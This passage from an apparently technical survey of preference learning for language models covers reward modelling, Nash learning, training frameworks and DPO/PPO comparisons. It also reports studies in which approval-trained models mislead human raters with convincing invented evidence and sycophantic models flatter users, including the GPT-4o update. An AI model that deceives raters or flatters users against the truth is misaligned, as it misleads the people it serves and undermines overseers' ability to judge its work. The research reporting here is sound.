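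new π(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × exp( η × p(y beats π_mix) )

where η sets the size of the step. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. This guarantee covers an idealised policy that stores a separate probability for each response. For a real language model, Munos and others approximate the mixture one token at a time.

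The experimental evidence is thin. Munos and others trained models to summarise text and used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. It chose their best Nash-MD model over an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, and a model trained by playing against itself over the same baseline 49% of the time. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the methods used different learned models of preference, and say they weren't trying to show that either approach is better. Swamy and others tested their method on simulated control tasks, not language, and found that it needed fewer samples than methods with a reward model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a more stable version.

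Both groups present Nash learning as better suited to diverse preferences, which is only partly true. Munos and others give an example with three kinds of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time, while maximising reward gives only one, and a tiny change in the population changes which one. But the divided raters' preferences don't form a cycle. A beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium gives A every time. The 45% therefore always get their last choice, whereas the fitted reward would have given them their first.

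Swamy and others also worry about two responses that each please half the population, because a small error in a reward model could lead the policy to give only one of them. Nash learning doesn't solve this. If 50.1% prefer the first response, the only equilibrium is to give it always, and if exactly 50% prefer it, always giving it is still an equilibrium. A KL penalty would keep some variety in both cases, but it does that for ordinary RLHF too.

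### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and others instead train the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree or are judging by different standards. When the mean-and-variance version was trained on the helpfulness data alone, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when the model was trained on both.

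A developer can then score each response cautiously, using the level that its reward has only a 1% chance of falling below. When the fixed-levels version was scored this way, the harmful response scored higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for the standard combined model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious scoring, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, at 31% and 32%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. Cautious scoring also penalises any response that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

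If developers know who made each choice, they can fit a separate reward for each group. With the divided raters, this would recover both rankings exactly. But each reward is then fitted to fewer comparisons, developers have to collect personal information, and someone must still decide which reward to use for a new user. Guessing the groups from pooled choices is less reliable, because an even split between two responses may come from two groups with opposite preferences or from raters with no preference.

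Social choice theory offers other ways of combining the votes. The Copeland rule picks the response that beats the most others, which is A for the divided raters. In the cycle, every response beats one other, so the rule produces a tie. Swamy and others liken reward models to this rule, but their formula adds up margins of victory and so matches the Borda count when raters are split. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. It is still better for a developer to choose a rule deliberately than to use the Borda count without meaning to.

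### The case for keeping one score

The Bradley–Terry model remains in use despite these objections, partly because it needs little compute and a single number is easy to train on. Kim and colleagues still adopted it as the standard assumption in January 2026. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single number with a probability distribution but keeps Bradley–Terry as a special case.

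A more principled defence is Siththaranjan and others' proof that the fitted rewards rank responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The deviations can be normal or uniform, so the exact shape of the sigmoid matters little. The assumption about deviations is plausible when raters agree on what they want and merely make mistakes, as when they judge answers to a sum or a request to fix a bug.

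Sun and others go further and argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If the aim is to find the better response, it doesn't matter whether the model predicts that 70% or 90% of people prefer B to A. They show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response wins or loses, can also recover the order. They compare the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

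Their argument holds when a program generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, but not for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the size of the rewards determines how far the policy moves. With the old model from the earlier example and β = 1, the best policy gives C 53% of the time if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 rank the responses in the same order, but the best policy then gives C more than 99.9% of the time.

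The argument also works only if there is a correct order, and divided raters don't have one. Zhao calls the Bradley–Terry model a local approximation to a complex process, and it is probably a good one for prompts where people want the same thing. Where people want different things, more data won't improve it. With another million evenly sampled comparisons from the divided raters, the model would still rank B first and wrongly predict that most people prefer B to A.

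## Whether the responses people choose are good ones

Training on raters' choices could make a model worse even if every rater agreed, so that a single reward fitted their choices perfectly. The argument that it makes a model better is roughly that people choose the response that gives them more of what they want, and that what they want from a response is generally good for them. A model that writes more of what people choose would therefore do them more good.

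People often choose the response that gives them what they want, and what they want is often good for them. Someone who asks for a shorter email and picks the shorter draft knows what they want and gets it. But a rater who wants a correct answer may pick a wrong one that looks correct. People can also get exactly what they wanted and be worse off for it, as when someone about to quit their job wants to hear that the plan is brilliant.

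### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes the first kind of failure more common. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

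They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

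Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, so they had good reason to judge accurately. They approved the trained models' responses more often than the earlier ones, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the trained models were barely more often correct.

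| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong responses approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The trained models gave more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less often partway through. The programs they wrote became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazy.

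Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiment. During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and reward models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason step by step. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

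They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. They did find that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. When they brought back the missing and shortened stories but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference, though they didn't test the other changes separately.

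The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be taken as the usual effect of RLHF. But the trained models did mislead real people, after training in which the policy mostly couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Some raters can't recognise the right answer either, such as a contractor who grades a summary of a lease without having read the lease. Whether a choice shows what the rater wants depends heavily on what the rater can check. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled raters far less often.

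### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human choices encourage models to agree with users. The paper used GPT-4 to describe how the two responses in each of 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of helpfulness judgements differed on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also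 favoured truthful responses.

Another experiment used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, because a program had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

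These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic reply didn't flatter them. They also weren't allowed to look anything up. When they chose that reply, they had probably been fooled, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the first premise than against the second.

Agreement isn't always a fault either, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In three human preference datasets, people chose the more validating response somewhat more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and others had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In all three, the most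 common result was a tie, with both responses equally validating.

A large difference between the datasets is not visible in these averages. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection method matters, because Chatbot Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment may encourage raters to think about values. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

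Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had people rate their own conversations. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to putting agreement first, with one version left at its default. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version gave the right final answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect, at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the most sycophantic version. They also rated it lower than the default on trust and satisfaction.

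The policy questions had no right answer, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the tone. Cheng and others provide more direct evidence against the second premise. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, people tended to trust and prefer sycophantic responses about their personal conflicts, but came away surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

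### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

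OpenAI was more specific in its second post, published on 2 May, explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings reward.

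A few expert testers had warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, though none of those required for launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. The update may well have been a success by the survey's definition, which requires that people prefer the new responses to the old ones.

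Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include any thumbs-up data. Keeping only the thumbs-down data wouldn't remove the risk, because people can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome correction. Chandna and colleagues sensibly distinguish users from paid annotators. An annotator judging a stranger's conversation can be fooled but has little reason to enjoy the flattery, whereas a user can be fooled and may also enjoy it.

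### How much preference learning is to blame

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, although many researchers have assumed that models become sycophantic during it. The models' developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and the paper tested these copies on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. In every one, the sycophancy score after SFT was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by about four percentage points on average.

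*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints and found that models before SFT rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every checkpoint from SFT onward did. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, pretrained models instead abandoned correct answers more often than models at any later stage. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises the benchmark behind that test for changing the timing and the strength of the user's objection at the same time. Pretrained models are also bad at holding a conversation, so they may change their answers for reasons unrelated to deference.

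Human preferences could still contribute to sycophancy indirectly. Developers, including OpenAI, often use existing models to write some of the SFT responses, and a new model may then copy the sycophancy that an older one learned from raters. Besides, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out of the model, whatever its origin.

### Preferences and values

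*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating raters' choices as the goal, and the objection would still apply if raters had unlimited time and no vanity. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a recorded choice leaves out the reasons. For example, someone may pick a tactful rejection letter over a blunt one because it is kinder and just as honest. That choice doesn't tell us whether they would still want a tactful letter if it were misleading. Using a single reward also assumes that kindness and honesty can always be traded against each other, which some people would deny.

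They also question the usual model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)). Here U(c) is the option's value to the chooser, and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, with βU as the reward. Tan and others cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if we favour simple explanations.

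For example, suppose a rater picks the first of two responses 73% of the time. This fits a rater with β = 1 for whom the first response is better by 1. It fits equally well if the first response is worse by 1 and the rater has β = −1, meaning they tend to pick what they like less. The second explanation is implausible, but we need knowledge from outside the choices to reject it. We also need such knowledge to decide whether someone who picks flattery wants it, or wants candour but gives in to flattery.

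Tan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems meet the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected have a say in those standards. We judge professionals this way. A pharmacist who sells the wrong drug has done a bad job even if the customer leaves happy. But somebody must still check whether each response meets the standard, and if developers ask raters which of two responses meets it better, a persuasive wrong answer can still fool them. The proposal therefore answers the objection to the second premise better than the objection to the first.

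### Better feedback and written rules

The first premise is more likely to hold when raters have more time and expertise. The correct answers in the question-answering task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues consider such checking too expensive for large-scale training. Asking more people and taking the majority view is cheaper, but it corrects only individual mistakes, not those that most people make.

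Developers can also assist the raters, for example by having a second model write extra tests for a program, point out flaws in a response or argue the opposing side. This seems promising for cases like the faulty programs, which passed the students' few tests but failed others. But Wen and others note that researchers have seldom tried such methods on errors as subtle and misleading as the ones their models produced.

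Written principles address both premises, because a rule can require an accurate answer that the user won't like. But they aren't enough on their own, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. It also said in 2025 that it was changing its training methods and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce sycophancy.

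In Naveed and Fain's study, instructions raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points over the default and barely changed scores on general knowledge. Sycophancy persisted beyond 2025, with GPT-5.4-mini taking the user's side on 72–80% of opinion questions with two possible answers when given no special instructions. Yang and others propose addressing sycophancy earlier, when selecting data for pretraining and SFT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing preference data so that raters' liking for agreement isn't concentrated in the cases where the user is wrong.

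Another option is to ask users for their verdict later. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who gets bad tax advice may be happy with it until the penalty arrives. But delayed verdicts are slow to collect and scarce, and it's hard to trace an outcome to one response among hundreds. They can also be misleading because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, people form their preferences partly through using these systems. Someone who is still satisfied after a year may have been well served, or may have come to want what the model provides.

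A defender of preference learning could accept all this and still say that preference is the least paternalistic standard. If people's choices don't decide what counts as a good response, the developer's opinions will, and a company that overrules hundreds of millions of adults for their own good deserves suspicion. This is a serious argument for matters of taste and for decisions that are the user's own to make, such as whether to quit a job, but it is much weaker for questions of fact. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the correct answer, so a pleasant wrong one doesn't respect their wishes.

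The argument also assumes that the people choosing are the people affected, but raters are often contractors choosing for strangers. Users also have more than one preference, and these can conflict. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. If a user asks an assistant to be blunt and then gives a blunt reply a thumbs-down, a developer who trains on the thumbs-down also overrules the user's request.

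## The four elements and how they work together

To learn from people's choices, a developer has to turn them into changes in a model's parameters. Gao and colleagues propose dividing this process into four elements. The model is the language model in training, together with its reference policy if it has one. The data are the prompts and responses that it learns from, whoever wrote them. Feedback is any signal about which responses are better that affects the update, such as a person's label, a reward model's score or the result of running a program's tests. The algorithm is the procedure that uses the other three to compute new parameters.

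### The training loop

Gao and colleagues write the process as a loop. Before it starts, the program copies the model if the algorithm needs a reference policy. When feedback arrives live, while training runs, each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts with no responses attached.
2. Have the current model write responses to them.
3. Get feedback on those responses, for example from a reward model.
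4. Give the prompts, responses, feedback, model and reference policy to the algorithm, which updates the model.

The updated model then writes the responses to the next batch.

When the feedback is stored, a single step replaces the first three. The program reads a batch of prompts, responses and verdicts from an existing dataset. The update works as before, but the model writes nothing during training. Suppose the model picks up a habit of comparing mortgages to library books. If no stored response contains that comparison, the dataset has no verdict on it, whereas a live judge could penalise it as soon as it appeared.

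Developers can usually run the same algorithm on stored responses or on ones the model has just written, because the update step is the same. DPO, for example, normally trains on stored pairs, but it can also train on new pairs if there is a way to compare the two responses.

The loop omits some steps. It copies the reference policy only once, though Gao and colleagues also describe methods that replace or gradually update it during training. It begins after the developer has trained any reward model, so in RLHF it doesn't include the human comparisons.

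### One formula for the update

The formula for the update comes from an earlier paper on training models to solve maths problems. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, showed that they could write several training methods in the same form:

update = average over (x, y) of (1/|y|) × Σ c(x, y, t) × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the |y| tokens of the response. The term starting with ∇, the gradient, is the change in the model's parameters that would raise the log-probability of token t fastest. The update makes the token more likely if the gradient coefficient c is positive and less likely if it is negative. If c is zero, the token has no effect on the update.

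In the example with responses A, B and C, the old model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose each response is a single token, and the model's only parameters are three scores that it exponentiates and rescales to get these probabilities. The program draws B and takes a step of size 1. With a coefficient of 1, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.56, and with a coefficient of 0.5 it rises to 0.43. With a coefficient of −1, it falls to 0.12. Almost all of the probability that B loses goes to A, which rises from 0.50 to 0.68, while C stays at 0.20. Penalising B, a mediocre response, has mainly made A, the worst one, more common. A negative coefficient lowers the probability of one response but gives no information about which other response would be better.

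Because the formula divides by |y|, a token in a 400-token response counts a quarter as much as a token in a 100-token response if the coefficients are equal. The original version of DPO sums the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so its coefficient has to include the response's length to fit the formula.

The formula is a useful common notation, but two methods can share it and still behave very differently, because nearly everything that distinguishes them is in the coefficient and in the choice of responses to average over. If an objective depends on the model only through the probabilities of the tokens in the data, the chain rule from calculus always gives an update of this form. Gao and colleagues therefore read too much into the formula when they take it as a sign that reinforcement learning and methods resembling SFT have much the same underlying objective.

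Shao and colleagues divided the formula into the data source, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into coefficients. Gao and colleagues called the reward function "feedback" and added the model as a fourth element. They wrote chapters on data, feedback, algorithms and evaluation, but not on the model.

### Four methods side by side

The table describes four common methods. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has a model write several responses, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trains an extra model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, drops the critic to save memory and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

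| Method | Model | Data | Feedback | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Starts from the SFT model, with no reference policy | Prompts, with responses that the SFT model wrote beforehand | A rule that marks each answer right or wrong | Raises the probability of every correct response equally and ignores the rest |
| DPO | Starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy as reference | Prompts, each with two stored responses | A label for the better response, from a person or a rule | Raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's |
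| PPO | Starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy as reference | Prompts, with responses that the policy writes during training | A reward model's score | Favours responses that score better than the critic predicted |
| GRPO | Starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy as reference | Prompts, each with a group of responses that the policy writes during training | A reward model's score | Favours responses that score above their group's average |

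These are typical choices, and a developer can change one entry without changing the rest of its row. For example, RFT can use a reward model instead of the rule.

PPO's critic fits best under the algorithm, though not perfectly. It is a model, but the developer discards it after training, and it doesn't supply the reward. It only affects how PPO turns rewards into coefficients.

Listing the elements also makes it easier to see what an experiment tested. Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with a version of RFT in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. GRPO did better on two maths benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they attributed the gain to its coefficients, which vary with the reward and can be negative. But GRPO used a reward model, while RFT used a rule that checked the final answer. Because the feedback changed along with the algorithm, we can't tell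 from this experiment how much of the gain came from the coefficients.

### The starting policy

The starting model determines which responses training has to work with. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 64 responses to each question, and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They then sampled many answers to each question from the model before and after training. The trained model's most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of its answers was right had not improved. GRPO had apparently taught the model to prefer correct answers that it could already find. They suggest that this may be partly because they reused questions from SFT and used a simple sampling method.

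Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much the choice of model matters on APPS, a set of competitive programming problems. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model for programming. A model solved a problem if at least one of its five programs passed every test. They ran DPO and PPO with the pretrained model as the reference, then again with a version that had been through SFT and was closer to the preference data:

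| Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO performs worse when the model's own responses differ from those in the preference data. The reference policy probably isn't the only cause of this result. In a matching experiment on safety, they used one model as both the starting policy and the reference, and they seem to have done the same here. If so, DPO in the top row also started from a model that was much weaker at programming.

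Starting DPO from the SFT model raised its score to 12.8%, but the SFT model already averaged about 12.7% without preference training, when the reported results are weighted by the number of problems at each difficulty level. So DPO failed badly when it started from the pretrained model and left performance about the same when it started from the SFT model. PPO improved on the SFT model by a little over two percentage points.

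The results of the safety experiment were more mixed, with DPO more sensitive than PPO to the starting model on safety but not on helpfulness. Xu and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained to follow general instructions, then gave it extra SFT on safe responses. The extra SFT raised the share of safe responses after DPO from 55.4% to 71.8%. After PPO, the share rose only from 99.5% to 99.6%, but it had almost no room to rise. Another model scored helpfulness, and the extra SFT raised that score by 2.78 points after PPO and 2.57 after DPO.

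### The reference policy

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's sensitivity with a small example. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response was preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the rest between the first and the third. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though the comparison didn't include the third response.

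PPO avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy itself generates, and the penalty would be infinite for a response that the reference policy never generates. With real language models, the penalty for such a response is large but finite, so a high enough reward can outweigh it.

The reference policy modestly helped PPO in the coding experiment. When Xu and colleagues set the penalty's weight β to zero, PPO solved 13.0% of the problems, compared with 15.1% at β = 0.1 and 14.9% at β = 0.2. On a dialogue task, β = 0.2 did worse than no penalty. DPO can't run with β = 0 because its loss is then the same for every policy.

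Gao and colleagues list SimPO and ORPO, two relatives of DPO, among the methods that don't use a reference policy. Other methods update the reference during training. Xu and colleagues let it slowly follow the policy during PPO, reasoning that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, this raised the share of medium-difficulty problems solved from 14.6% to 18.0%, but on dialogue it made almost no difference. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO that trains in rounds and resets the reference to the current policy after each round. Each reset allows the policy to move further from where it began, as with REBEL.

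### Size

Larger models gained more from PPO in the coding experiments. These are the shares of medium-difficulty APPS problems that Xu and colleagues report for Code Llama, with DPO trained on programs that the model itself had mostly written:

| Parameters | SFT only | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7.8% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| 13 billion | 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| 34 billion | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |

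PPO had no effect on the smallest model's score but raised the largest model's by almost eight points. One explanation is that a larger model writes correct programs more often, so it has more successes to learn from. But these results come from one family of models, now outdated, and from a task where tests give almost perfect feedback. If a reward model scored the responses instead, a larger policy might also become better at finding responses that score well but aren't good.

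### Where the division gets blurred

A stored label seems to be both data and feedback. Gao and colleagues include the label, r, in each item of preference data, (x, y, r). Their chapter on data lists datasets of human comparisons, and the next chapter counts labelled datasets as a form of feedback. The simplest solution is to treat the prompt and responses as data and the label as feedback, even if they are all in the same file. A developer can then ask whether a bad dataset has bad responses or bad labels, which need different fixes. If the labels are wrong, new raters can judge the same responses.

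This doesn't settle every case, because feedback can also decide which responses stay in the data. RFT can be described as the developer deleting the wrong answers or as the algorithm giving them a coefficient of zero. These descriptions differ only in the size of the update. If four of ten answers are correct, averaging over all ten gives an update 0.4 times as large as averaging over the four, in the same direction. SFT gives every response a coefficient of 1, but the choice of examples is hidden feedback of the same kind.

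The role of human comparisons also depends on the method. Replacing a preference dataset changes both the data and the feedback in DPO, but only the feedback in PPO, which does not train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Training-free methods are harder to fit into the four elements. Gao and colleagues count them as a type of algorithm, although these methods leave the language model's parameters unchanged and so have no gradient. Some change the prompt by adding examples or rewriting the user's request. Others change the response by blocking harmful tokens as the model writes or passing the finished text to a second model for revision. The name "training-free" is slightly misleading, since a developer may have to train the model that does the rewriting.

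Training-free methods can change responses as much as training does. If a program draws four responses from the old model in the running example and shows the user the best one, users see C 59% of the time, up from 20% for a single draw. The best trained policy at β = 1 gives C 53% of the time. But training-free methods don't meet the survey's definition, which requires a new model with new parameters. They would fit only if "the model" meant the whole system the user deals with, including its instructions and any program that chooses between its responses. That reading is reasonable for judging results, but the training loop and the general formula don't apply to it.

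### Other ways to divide the subject

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also have four parts, but theirs are preference data, learning algorithm, reward model and the prompts used in policy training. They varied these factors one at a time and ranked them by how much they improved the results, in the order of this table:

| Change | Elements it affects | Largest reported gain |
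|---|---|---|
| Better preference data | Data and feedback | 8%, in instruction following and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | Algorithm, data and feedback | 2.5% in maths, 1.2% in general domains |
| Larger reward model | Feedback | 5% in maths, marginal elsewhere |
| Extra unlabelled prompts | Data | Smallest of the four |

The factors are useful to a developer deciding where to spend money, because each is something to buy or build, but they don't isolate the elements. Moving from DPO to PPO changes the algorithm, but it also replaces stored responses with new ones and replaces labels with a reward model's scores. The reward model and the extra prompts matter only for methods like PPO, since DPO uses neither. The starting model isn't one of the factors.

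The ranking also depends on which options Ivison and colleagues compared. A factor looks more important if the options they tried for it were very different, and the table lists maximum gains. In maths, the larger reward model brought gains of up to 5% and PPO up to 2.5%, yet the reward model ranks below the algorithm because it helped little elsewhere. A co-author writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do, and that one widely used software library already had seven loss functions for DPO alone. It therefore seems unwise to spend weeks choosing a loss function.

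But no ranking of the elements can hold in every case, because the effect of one depends on the others. In the coding experiment by Xu and colleagues, switching from DPO to PPO improved the result by 13.6 points with the pretrained model but by only 2.3 points with the SFT model. Someone who ran only the second comparison would conclude that the choice of algorithm makes little difference.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by who wrote the responses. One group learns from responses written by people, other models or earlier versions of the policy, and the other learns from responses written by the current policy. The paper treats the feedback and the form of the loss as secondary, because the source of the responses determines which mistakes training can correct. For example, training a model only on experts' proofs doesn't give it practice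 at recovering from its own mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues' scheme still has much in common with the four elements. They write a general objective in which a function J depends on the model's parameters, a prompt, a response and any extra signal such as a label or a reward. These inputs correspond to the model, the data and the feedback, and J is the algorithm. But Zhao and colleagues consider the source of the data the most important fact about a method. Gao and colleagues refuse to classify algorithms by data source because the same algorithm can use either one, and DPO does appear in both of Zhao and colleagues' groups.

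The four elements are more useful to someone writing the training code, since each corresponds to something the code needs. But when training isn't working, it is often better to look at the source of the responses. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between making a model more likely to choose good responses it already writes and teaching it responses it practically never writes. GRPO seems to have done the first with the maths model. If a model gets a problem wrong in all 64 attempts, RFT gives every attempt a coefficient of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A correct solution written by someone else would at least give it something to learn from. Xu and colleagues supplied such solutions to DPO whenever none of the model's own programs passed the tests, but DPO still did no better than SFT.

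## Feedback given directly by people and by rules

Gao and colleagues divide feedback into direct and model-based. They call feedback direct if developers can get it without training a special reward model. Direct feedback includes human labels and the results of hand-written rules, such as checking a maths answer.

They don't keep to this definition. They class grades from GPT-4 as model-based feedback, even though a developer who asks GPT-4 to grade responses needs no special reward model. They also list a machine translation method among the hand-written rules, but it relies on a learned model to estimate how good each translation is, so it works much more like a reward model than a rule.

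Feedback is model-based if a learned model produces the verdict, and direct if a person or a fixed rule does. GPT-4's grades and the translation scores are therefore both model-based. Stored labels are also classified by their origin. UltraFeedback's labels are model-based because GPT-4 produced them, even though a developer can download and use them just as they would human labels.

The distinction between direct feedback and feedback from a learned model matters because the model can be unreliable on unfamiliar responses, which is one reason for the KL penalty. People and rules are sometimes wrong too, but a developer can ask a rater for reasons or read the rule.

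### Forms of human label

Raters can do more than pick the better of two responses. The number of possible answers limits how much a single label can convey:

| Label | Possible answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 2 | How much better the chosen one is, and whether either is any good |
| Choice with a strength, from "slightly" to "much" better | 6 | Whether either is any good |
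| Best of four | 4 | The order of the other three |
| Ranking of four, without ties | 24 | The size of the gaps |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response | 2 | How it compares with any other response |
| Written edit | Unlimited | Whether the rater would have preferred a completely different response |

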